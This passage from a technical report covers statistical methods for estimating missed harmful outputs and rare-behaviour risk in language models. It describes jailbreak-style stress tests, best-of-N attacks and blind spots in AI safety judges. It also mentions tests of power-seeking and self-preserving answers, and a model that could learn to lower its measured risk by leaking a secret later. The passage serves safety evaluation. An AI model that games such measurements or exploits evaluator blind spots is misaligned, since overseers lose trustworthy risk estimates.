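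Mistaken human labels get the same large weights. If people wrongly label one in 1,000 harmless outputs as harmful, the 2,000 labelled unflagged outputs in the original example will include about two such mistakes. Half of the four apparent misses would then be mistakes, and the true recall would be about 86% instead of 75%. Several people should therefore check every output labelled harmful in a heavily weighted stratum. They should also recheck some of the outputs labelled harmless, because overlooking a harmful output there makes recall look too high.

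### Importance sampling

Importance sampling takes stratification further by giving every output its own chance of selection. If a simple random draw would pick output i with probability pᵢ, and the developer picks it with probability qᵢ instead, the estimated share of harmful outputs is

rate = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × pᵢ / qᵢ

where the sum runs over n independent draws. The ideal design would draw only harmful outputs, but a developer who could do that would have no need to sample. In practice, an automated score stands in for the unknown answer.

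At the image-sharing platform Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this method to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a policy. Each day they sample content with a weight of

views × (riskᵞ + ε)

where risk is the score from a safety model, γ sets how strongly the sample favours risky content, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. In production with γ = 1, the sample contained six to 11 times as many violations as one weighted by views alone.

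Favouring risky content too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In the team's simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample violated the policy, compared with 1.9% at γ = 1, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide. Violations that the safety model had scored as low-risk were so unlikely to be drawn that each one carried a very large weight, which reduced the effective sample size to about 1% of the number of labels.

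When the team made the risk scores less accurate in the simulation, the estimates stayed unbiased but the intervals widened by 27% to 63%. The effective sample size hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the wider intervals. The team therefore also monitors the number of violations in each sample.

One protection, which *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calls defensive sampling, is to draw part of the sample by simple random sampling. If a tenth of the draws are made this way, qᵢ is at least a tenth of pᵢ, so no output can count for more than ten times what it would in a simple random sample.

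Another is to combine the two methods. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide outputs into strata, give each stratum labels in proportion to its size, and use importance sampling within it:

rate = Σⱼ Wⱼ × (1/nⱼ) × Σ yᵢ × pᵢ / qᵢ

Here Wⱼ is stratum j's share of all outputs, nⱼ is its number of labels, and pᵢ and qᵢ are now probabilities within the stratum. Fixing the number of labels in each stratum keeps a random draw from landing almost entirely in one stratum. On a private Amazon dataset where the classifier was wrong 0.44% of the time, 500 labels chosen by combining stratification with importance sampling gave a mean squared error 6.3 times lower than a simple random sample, compared with 4.2 times for importance sampling alone and 2.6 times for stratification alone.

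The combination isn't always best. Importance sampling alone did slightly better with 2,500 labels on the same data, and clearly better on a set of handwritten digits. But on a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores it relied on were poor, while the combination did 1.65 times better. The paper measures a classifier's overall error rate. The gains for recall could be smaller, since estimating recall depends on finding the misses with the safest scores.

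Importance sampling can also apply to outputs that a model has not yet produced. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate the chance that one sampled answer to a given query is harmful, which they call the elicitation probability. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations towards compliance, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But an automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If a judge misses a third of the harmful answers, the estimate will be about a third too low, however many samples the developer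 takes.

### Other ways to find misses

Developers often look for misses with methods other than random sampling. Some can find many more examples per label, but few can measure recall on their own.

A common method is to run a second, different evaluator and have people read the outputs that only it flags. Suppose it flags 500 of the 99,000 outputs that the first evaluator didn't flag, and people find that 50 of those 500 are harmful. The first evaluator therefore missed at least 50 harmful outputs, so its recall is at most about 92%. This doesn't set a lower limit on recall, because both evaluators may have missed many more. To get an unbiased estimate, the developer also has to sample the 98,500 outputs that neither evaluator flagged. If the first evaluator missed 198 harmful outputs in total, 148 of them are in that group. Labelling all 500 outputs that only the second evaluator flagged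 and 1,500 of the rest would then give an estimate about as uncertain as the one from the original 2,000 random labels. The second evaluator improves the estimate much more if it catches most of what the first one missed.

Capture–recapture tries to estimate the misses that neither evaluator caught. Biologists use it to count animals, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions its use for estimating how many faults a large piece of software contains. If one evaluator finds n₁ harmful outputs, another finds n₂, and m are in both sets, the estimated total is

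total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first evaluator found 600 and the second found 500, of which 450 were the same. The estimated total is 667, which would make the first evaluator's recall 90%, but the true total in this example is 798. The formula assumes that the second evaluator is equally likely to catch an output whether or not the first one caught it. Here it caught 75% of the outputs that the first evaluator caught and only 25% of those that the first evaluator missed. Judges often share mistakes, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found, so capture–recapture will usually overstate their recall. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) relies on the same assumption for human inspectors. The assumption would be more believable if one of the two sources were very different from a judge, such as user complaints.

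Developers can also plant outputs they know are harmful. If an evaluator flags 180 of 200 planted outputs, its recall on planted outputs is 90%, with a confidence interval of about 85% to 94%. That is much narrower than the interval from random sampling, but the estimate only applies to real outputs if the planted ones are equally hard to catch. Planting is better for testing a known weakness or checking whether human labellers are paying attention.

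Planted errors can also make a judge look worse than it is. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a test in which a judge seemed to raise false alarms about answers that had avoided a planted false claim. People reviewed 25 of these cases and found no real false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had correctly spotted a different error. The paper calls this a mechanism audit, not an estimate of prevalence, because the team chose the cases to explain the disagreement.

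Red teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke failures, finds examples but doesn't measure recall, the share of all failures that were found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports six measures, including the number of distinct failures found per unit of time, their severity and their novelty. None of the six is recall, because nobody knows the total number of failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) likewise ranks prompts by how much they deserve further testing without first estimating how often each one fails. That may be a better use of the budget for a developer who wants to fix problems. One confirmed failure is also enough to disprove a claim that the failure never happens.

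By oversampling outputs with extreme scores, a developer can both find misses and estimate how many there are, as long as every other output also has a known chance of selection and the labels are weighted to account for those chances. This is stratified or importance sampling. If the developer labelled only the 2,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs, it would find many misses but couldn't tell how many remained among the other 97,000.

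| Method | What it measures | What an unbiased estimate requires |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of unflagged outputs | Number of misses | Sound human labels |
| Oversampling extreme scores | Number of misses | A known chance above zero for every output, and weights |
| Outputs that only a second evaluator flags | Minimum number of misses | A random sample of the outputs that neither flagged |
| Capture–recapture | Total harmful outputs | Evaluators whose misses are unrelated |
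| Planted cases | Recall on planted outputs | Planted outputs that are as hard to catch as real ones |
| Red teaming | Nothing beyond the examples it finds | Not possible |

### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers faced the same problem when they began using software to search millions of documents for the ones they had to hand over to the other side. They call the documents that a search doesn't return the null set, and they call the share of the null set that is relevant elusion. An elusion test estimates that share from a random sample of the null set.

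In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* (2018), a dispute over drug prices, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois decided that such a test was reasonable even for a simple keyword search. The drug company objected that the test would be expensive but offered no evidence. The plaintiffs had proposed a sample large enough for a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence, or about 2,400 documents by the standard formula.

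A 2% margin is weak evidence about recall when relevant items are rare. In the example of 100,000 outputs, elusion is 0.2%, but 2% of the unflagged outputs would be 1,980, more than three times the number of harmful outputs the evaluator caught. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors for quoting margins like this as if they applied to recall, and so grossly exaggerating how accurately sampling can measure it.

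Other court orders require an estimate of recall itself. The same court's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) required random samples of 500 documents that the review had marked as relevant, 500 that people had marked as irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded. An expert had to label all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from, and the order gives the same weighted formula for recall as above. Blind labelling would also help when testing AI evaluators, because people who know that an evaluator passed an output may be less likely to call it harmful.

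The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia went further in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), asking for a margin of three percentage points on recall and capping the sample from the null set at 2,500 documents. Meeting that margin in the running example would take labels for more than 40,000 unflagged outputs, so the cap would apply. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) instead sets a rule for ending a review once a lower bound on recall reaches a goal.

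Both the chicken and the peanut orders treat a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but not as decisive. The parties must also consider what the missed documents contain. Severity-weighted recall serves a similar purpose for AI outputs.

### Correcting a reported harm rate for judge error

Sometimes a developer wants to know only how common harm is, and the evaluator has scored a new batch that nobody has labelled. The share it flags, y, includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Solving the equation in the first section for the true prevalence, x, gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

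x = (y − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

In the running example, the evaluator flags 1% of outputs, its recall is 75%, and its false positive rate is 400 in 99,202, or about 0.40%. The formula gives (1% − 0.40%) / (75% − 0.40%), or 0.80%, which matches the labels.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the two error rates. If the developer tests the evaluator on 1,000 harmless outputs and it flags four, the exact interval for the false positive rate is about 0.11% to 1.02%. The corrected prevalence is 1.2% at the lower end of that interval and slightly below zero at the upper end, a range too wide to be of much use.

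Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an approximate variance that covers all the sources of error:

variance = [y(1 − y)/n + (1 − x)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + x² × recall(1 − recall)/m₁] / (recall − FPR)²

Here n is the number of outputs the evaluator scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs that people labelled to measure its error rates. When harm is rare, x² is tiny, so uncertainty about recall adds little variance. In the example, with 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful labels, the false positive rate contributes about 33 times as much variance as recall does. The paper suggests running a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels between harmless and harmful outputs.

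The denominator, recall minus the false positive rate, is known as Youden's J. If J is 0.1, any error in the numerator becomes ten times larger. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Reusing error rates there led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate.

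The same arithmetic can turn a limit on true harm into a limit on flags, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does for failure rates in general. With the evaluator above, a limit of 0.1% on true harm becomes a limit of about 0.48% on the flagged share. The evaluator would still flag 0.40% of outputs from a model that never produced harm. To distinguish that model from one at the limit, the developer would have to know the false positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

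*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, avoids this problem by applying the correction only within the set of reports its search picked out. According to the study, prevalence across all reports is near one in 1,000, so even a small false positive rate would make the corrected count meaningless. The developer in the running example can do something similar by labelling 500 flagged outputs, which gives an estimate of 400 ± 30 false alarms. This is far more precise than the estimate from 1,000 harmless outputs.

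### Why false positives matter most for prevalence and least for absence

Dobi and colleagues show that false positives can greatly distort measured prevalence. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and a language model labels the sample with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. The measured prevalence would be 0.19%, nearly double the true value. With only 50% recall, it would be 0.15%, which is closer. When harm is rare, missed violations matter much less than false positives. The team therefore writes its prompts to minimize false positives while meeting a minimum recall.

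Accepting misses to avoid false positives is the right choice for tracking a rate, but not for claiming that a harm does not occur. Misses can lower a measured rate by 100% at most, while false positives can multiply it many times over. For someone following a trend, a rate that is 10% too low is a smaller problem than one that is 90% too high. But if every case is missed, the measured rate is zero even though the harm occurs, and anyone claiming that the harm is absent has to rule out that error.

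A developer looking for a severe harm can have people check every flagged output, so false positives add reading time but don't affect the final count, while missed outputs lower it. Suppose a model produced three outputs with working weapon instructions. If an evaluator's misses are independent, one with 75% recall for such outputs would miss all three about 2% of the time, and one with 20% recall would do so 51% of the time. The risk is higher if the same feature makes the evaluator miss all three.

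A judge tuned to measure prevalence may therefore be a poor choice for this search. On one of Pinterest's policies, Claude Opus 4.6 had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, but its recall was 14 points lower.

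## Extrapolating to more outputs than were tested

Labelling a sample shows how many harmful outputs an evaluator missed among outputs that already exist. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know about the outputs it will produce after release, which may be a million times as numerous. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful output, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 harmful outputs per million queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts failures by multiplying the failure rate in testing by the expected number of queries. This works when the test has found enough failures to measure a rate, but a test without failures would give a forecast of zero.

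A developer can learn more from a test than the number of failures, though. Language models choose words partly at random, so a query that got a refusal might get a harmful answer on another try. Angell and colleagues gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times, choosing words partly at random. Some queries are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer, and a developer can measure how likely that is for the worst ones and extrapolate from those.

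### Extreme value theory

Engineers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It describes the highest values in a sample without a model of the ordinary ones.

One approach is to divide the data into equal blocks, such as years of river levels or batches of 100 queries, and keep only the highest value in each. If the distribution of these block maxima settles into a stable shape as the blocks grow, it belongs to one of three families. Fréchet distributions come from heavy tails, where extreme values can be very large, and Weibull distributions come from tails with a fixed upper limit. Gumbel distributions come from many tails in between, including those of the normal and exponential distributions.

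Block maxima waste data, because the second-highest value in one block may be higher than the maximum of another. The alternative is to keep every value above a high threshold. The amount y by which a value exceeds the threshold then approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξ × y / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ corresponds to the Fréchet family and a negative one to the Weibull family. When ξ is zero, the Gumbel case, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). A low threshold leaves more data to fit, but the formula may not yet hold there, as *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) notes.

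The shape parameter ξ has a large effect on a long extrapolation. With σ = 1, one in 1,000 exceedances is more than 1.9 above the threshold if ξ is −0.5, 6.9 if ξ is zero, and 61 if ξ is 0.5. But ξ is hard to estimate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) describes a pilot with 2,000 prompts, 100 of them above the threshold, in which adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were 0.91 and 0.92. Even those were misleading, because the toxicity scores could not go above 1 and some outputs piled up near that limit. When Zhou stretched the scores onto an unbounded scale and looked further into the tail, the estimates of ξ were between −0.18 and zero for all four models in the study.

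The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k for k exceedances. With only ten exceedances and a true ξ of zero, the 95% interval would be about −0.6 to 0.6, which is too wide to be useful.

### From a thousand queries to a forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid estimating ξ by assuming the Gumbel case. For each test query they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. They then convert it to a score, using natural logarithms:

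score = −log(−log p)

The score can take any value, while p must stay between 0 and 1, so every point on a straight line through the scores corresponds to a valid probability.

Let S(x) be the share of queries that score above x. In the Gumbel case, log S is close to a straight line when x is high:

log S(x) = a × x + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest test scores by ordinary least squares. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, infer from one of their graphs that the i-th highest of m scores gets an S of i/(m + 1). The highest of 1,000 scores would then count as a one-in-1,001 event.

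Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Putting this into the line gives −log n = a × Q(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues print log n − b where this formula has log n + b, but their minus sign does not follow from their previous line. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct sign. The forecast probability is then p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

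Suppose the top 1% of test queries reach a p of at least 0.0001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.001. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93, and the line through these points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. For the top one in 100,000 queries, log n is 11.5, so Q(n) is −1.36 and p is about 0.02. With the printed sign, p would be 0.99. The calculation is easier in base-10 logarithms, because on this line each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by 3/4.

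| Share of queries | Base-10 log of p | p | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | −4 | 0.0001 | measured |
| Top 0.1% | −3 | 0.001 | measured |
| Top 0.01% | −2.25 | 0.006 | forecast |
| Top 0.001% | −1.69 | 0.02 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. One is worst-query risk, the highest p among n queries. They forecast it as the value of p that one query in n exceeds, which is 0.02 for 100,000 queries in the example.

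Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold. The forecast is 1/n, where n is the point at which the line reaches that threshold. In the example, the line reaches a p of 0.1 at an n of about 6.6 million, so about one query in 6.6 million would produce the behaviour at least a tenth of the time.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of n queries once:

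aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues estimate aggregate risk by simulation, drawing ordinary values of p from the test results and extreme ones from the line. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. In the example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries has about a 2% chance of producing a harmful output, but the riskiest 1% together have a 42% chance of producing at least one.

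### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 chemical and biological hazards. For each, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a dangerous fact. The team put the queries to two other Claude models and the base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores.

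| Average error, in orders of magnitude | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The better method was still far from precise, since an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. For worst-query risk, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The better method's average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method hardly improved.

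The straight-line method underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. But even a developer who knew exactly Q(n), the score that one in n queries exceeds, would underestimate the highest of n scores 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds Q(n). The straight-line method's rate is well below 63%, so it tends to forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this to the method's assumption that the highest of 1,000 scores is a one-in-1,001 event. On a logarithmic scale, the highest score is rarer than that on average, so the fitted line rises too fast. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but the size of the overestimate depends on the tail of the score distribution, so a developer can't treat it as a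 fixed safety margin.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be calculated exactly. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a keyword. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much higher in this test. The error was also 0.17 when measured as a difference in probability, compared with less than 0.02 in the main experiment.

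The method also worked on queries that were not attacks. The team generated 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how often each set led Claude to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. When none of the test instructions had made the bad answer the more likely one, the method's average error in estimating worst-query risk was 0.19 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method.

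None of these forecasts went beyond 1,000 times the number of test queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

### Where the straight line fails

Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel assumption partly by analogy with training. A language model's error falls predictably as developers use more computing power to train it, and searching through more queries for a harmful one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but does not guarantee one. The forecast is too low if high scores are more common than the line implies, and too high if they are less common.

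With only ten points, the forecast is also sensitive to luck. In the two-point example, the forecast for the top 0.001% of queries would have been 0.06 if the top 0.1% had happened to reach 0.002 instead of 0.001, and 0.006 if they had reached only 0.0005. Fitting ten points reduces the effect of any one of them, but the highest few still have a large influence. Using more points reduces this noise but brings in less extreme queries, which may follow a different line. In one of their experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum used the top 50 of 250 scores because fewer points would have given a large forecast error even if the tail were perfectly straight.

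A rare kind of query can cause a much larger error. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including no such query, while a million queries in deployment would include about 100. Extrapolating from a test without any would miss the trick's effect, even if the tested queries fit a line perfectly.

Forecasts for real conversations can be far too low, making a model look safer than it is. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst deployment size for each model, the typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, with no clear trend as models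 got larger. These factors may not carry over to other settings, because 44 prompts is a small test and an offensive first word is a mild harm. But the result shows that we can't rely on forecasts being too high, as they tended to be in the original experiments.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test and a larger simulated deployment, and train the model so that the forecast from the test matches the results of the deployment. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords not seen in training. Direct safety training cut it by a factor of less than six. They warn that a model trained this way could learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

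### Estimating low probabilities directly

Another approach is to estimate a rare output's probability without waiting for it to occur. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) does this for single-word outputs of small models, over a precisely defined set of inputs. It compares importance sampling over inputs with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. Importance sampling did better, and both beat simple random sampling.

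*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. One method it covers splits the activations for each input into a part that favours the target word and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs, so a thousand inputs give a million combinations. But the estimate is biased if the two parts depend on each other, because many of the combinations could then never occur.

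Angell and colleagues use importance sampling over whole answers, which complements the straight line by reducing the compute needed to measure p. Jones and colleagues had relied on fixed sentences because sampling thousands of answers to each query required too much compute. Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst p among unseen queries with some success, but their unseen set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set, and a random split put rewordings of the same requests in both.

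### New queries and persistent attackers

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and small differences can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated p for the model Phi-4 rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand with the most harmful rewording. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart. So showing that test queries resemble real ones overall does little to support a forecast about the tail.

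Developers can reduce this problem by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model and measures how often it misbehaves. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately challenging prompts. OpenAI notes that simulating more traffic also covers more kinds of misbehaviour. Developers would still need to extrapolate to behaviours too rare to appear in the simulation, but the replayed conversations would be a more realistic starting point than invented queries.

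Attackers cause a harder problem because they can try again. If someone finds the query with a p of 0.02 from the example and sends it 50 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 64%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how many harmful requests will succeed after many attempts. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The forecast for N attempts, based on n attempts per request, is

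success after N = 1 − (1 − success after n) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from fitting the beta distribution to the test results. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 84% should succeed within 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed, was wrong by 12.

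These attempts were independent of each other, as were Jones and colleagues' queries. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next query, which raises p itself. A forecast based on queries from people who don't adapt is therefore not an upper bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

### What a faulty evaluator does to the forecast

All these methods need some way to recognise a harmful output. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the problem in terms of a property that a computer can check, such as the verdict of a "catastrophe detector". In practice the detector is a proxy evaluator, so a developer measures the chance that the evaluator flags an answer, which is recall × p + FPR × (1 − p), rather than p, the chance that the answer is harmful.

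The table shows how different evaluators would affect the result in the earlier example, where the line through the true values gives 0.021 for the top 0.001% of queries.

| Evaluator | Measured p, top 1% | Measured p, top 0.1% | Forecast, top 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Recall of 50% for every query | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.011 |
| Recall of 80%, then 40%, and falling | 0.00008 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
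| Perfect recall, 0.1% false positives | 0.0011 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Recall of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If recall is 50% for every query, the forecast of worst-query risk roughly halves. The forecast of aggregate risk for 100,000 queries, counting only the top 1%, falls from 42% to 24%. The error is larger for behaviour frequency. The line reaches a p of 0.1 at 33 million queries instead of 6.6 million, so queries that dangerous appear five times rarer than they are. A developer who knows the recall, for instance from labelled samples, can correct all three forecasts by dividing each measured p by the recall before fitting the line.

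That correction fails if recall is lower for the worst queries. Suppose the queries that elicit harm most often also elicit the most severe harm, and the evaluator is worse at recognising severe harm. In the third row, its recall is 80% at the top 1% of queries and halves with every tenfold step into the tail. The measured tail diverges from the true one, and the forecast is too low by a factor of more than four. Checking the forecast after release with the same evaluator would not reveal the error. Recall at the top 0.001% would be 10%, so the evaluator would measure a p of 0.002, and the developer would conclude that the forecast of 0.005 had been cautious.

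A forecast can accurately predict a judge's verdicts without establishing how much harm there is, as the results of Feng and colleagues show. They made random changes to the letters in harmful requests and sent the results to Llama-3.1-8B. According to one judge, 98% of requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts, and according to another, 88% did. The forecasts from 100 attempts were 96% and 89%, each close to its own judge's later verdicts. At least one judge must have been wrong about some requests, but the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't show which.

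False alarms can also lower the forecast. A false positive rate of 0.1% raises the measured p of every query by about 0.001. That multiplies the lower of the two measured values by 11 but only doubles the higher one, so p appears to grow more slowly with the number of queries. People can remove this error by checking the flagged answers. If the false positive rate varies between queries, the ten highest scores may belong to harmless queries that confuse the evaluator, and the line would then be fitted to false alarms.

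In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues count only fixed sentences as dangerous answers. This is like using an evaluator with almost no false alarms but very low recall, because it misses dangerous answers that are worded differently. That is acceptable for testing whether the tail follows a straight line, but a developer who used the resulting probabilities to decide whether a model was safe to release would greatly underestimate the risk.

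If an evaluator never recognises some kind of harm, such as dangerous instructions in a language it reads poorly, queries that elicit only that harm have a measured p of zero. They get the lowest possible score, so they never affect the line. The forecast for that harm would still be zero after testing a million queries instead of a thousand, or after importance sampling with the same evaluator.

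## What audits of AI judges have found

Audits of AI judges rarely measure tail recall. Most compare a judge's scores with human ratings across all outputs. A few report recall, or the numbers needed to calculate it, but for everything that people called harmful or persuasive, mild and severe cases together. The audits still show which kinds of output judges tend to miss, and whether different judges miss the same ones.

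### How well judges predict readers' reactions

Xu and colleagues compared eight judges with human readers on 290 disinformation articles, using 2,043 human ratings, or about seven per article. The judges ranked the articles differently from readers and usually scored them more harshly. Harsh scores make disinformation look less dangerous than it is, though they are easier to correct than a poor ranking. The study compared overall scores, rankings and the text features that readers and judges responded to, but did not measure tail recall. Any estimate of tail recall from these data would be rough, because each article has only about seven noisy ratings and the most convincing 5% contains only about 15 articles.

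Kanaan and colleagues also found weak agreement in their misinformation study. Two people rated how trustworthy each of 180 generated narratives would seem to an average reader. Their average rating correlated at only 0.22 with the score from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. A narrative the judge accepted as credible and shareable had about a 59% chance of a higher human rating than one it rejected (AUC 0.594).

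The two human raters correlated with each other at only 0.44, so noise in their ratings explains some of the judge's poor result, but not much. A perfect judge could have reached a correlation of about 0.78, and correcting for the noise raises this judge's correlation only from 0.22 to about 0.28.

Kanaan and colleagues did not measure tail recall either. If the scores were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.22 would put about three of the 18 narratives that people trusted most in the judge's own top 18, compared with about two by guessing. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small, older model, so newer judges may do better. But one of its errors was systematic. When the team held the topic and event fixed, it accepted 90% of narratives written as news reports and only 45% of those that told the reader to do something.

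*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) measured changed minds more directly than ratings of trustworthiness do. It used data from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. The data consisted of 3,016 pairs of replies. The two replies in each pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the part of the poster and judged each reply separately. Their agreement with the real posters, corrected for chance (kappa), was between 0.08 and 0.18.

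Half of the replies in this set had persuaded the poster. On a balanced set like this, kappa equals recall minus the false positive rate, so even the best model, GPT-5.5, flagged persuasive replies only about 18 percentage points more often than unpersuasive ones. The paper gives each model's errors as a share of all its judgments. Doubling those shares gives the error rates within each half:

| Model | Recall of persuasive replies | False positive rate | Difference |
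|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 11 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 13 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 9 points |

Gemini flagged 84% of the persuasive replies, but it also flagged three-quarters of the unpersuasive ones, so its recall alone could make it look like a good detector. If only 1% of replies were persuasive, 1.1% of Gemini's flags and 1.4% of GLM's would be correct, hardly better than the 1% expected from picking replies at random.

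These figures do not measure tail recall, because a reply that persuades one poster might not persuade most readers. The test may also be very hard, because whether a reply succeeds depends partly on the poster, and other people might not predict it much better than the models did.

### Emotion, novelty and claims the judge rejects

AI judges and people agree about some of what makes writing persuasive. In the forum data, both favored longer replies and replies with links. Their disagreements follow a pattern, which makes them more worrying for anyone looking for the worst outputs.

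Xu and colleagues found that judges penalised emotional intensity more than readers did and gave more weight to logical rigour. Chen and colleagues also found that models gave too little weight to emotional appeals, and too much to signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience. How much the models underweighted emotion is uncertain, because only about 1% of the replies, or roughly 60, relied on emotion alone. Replies whose wording differed more from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models.

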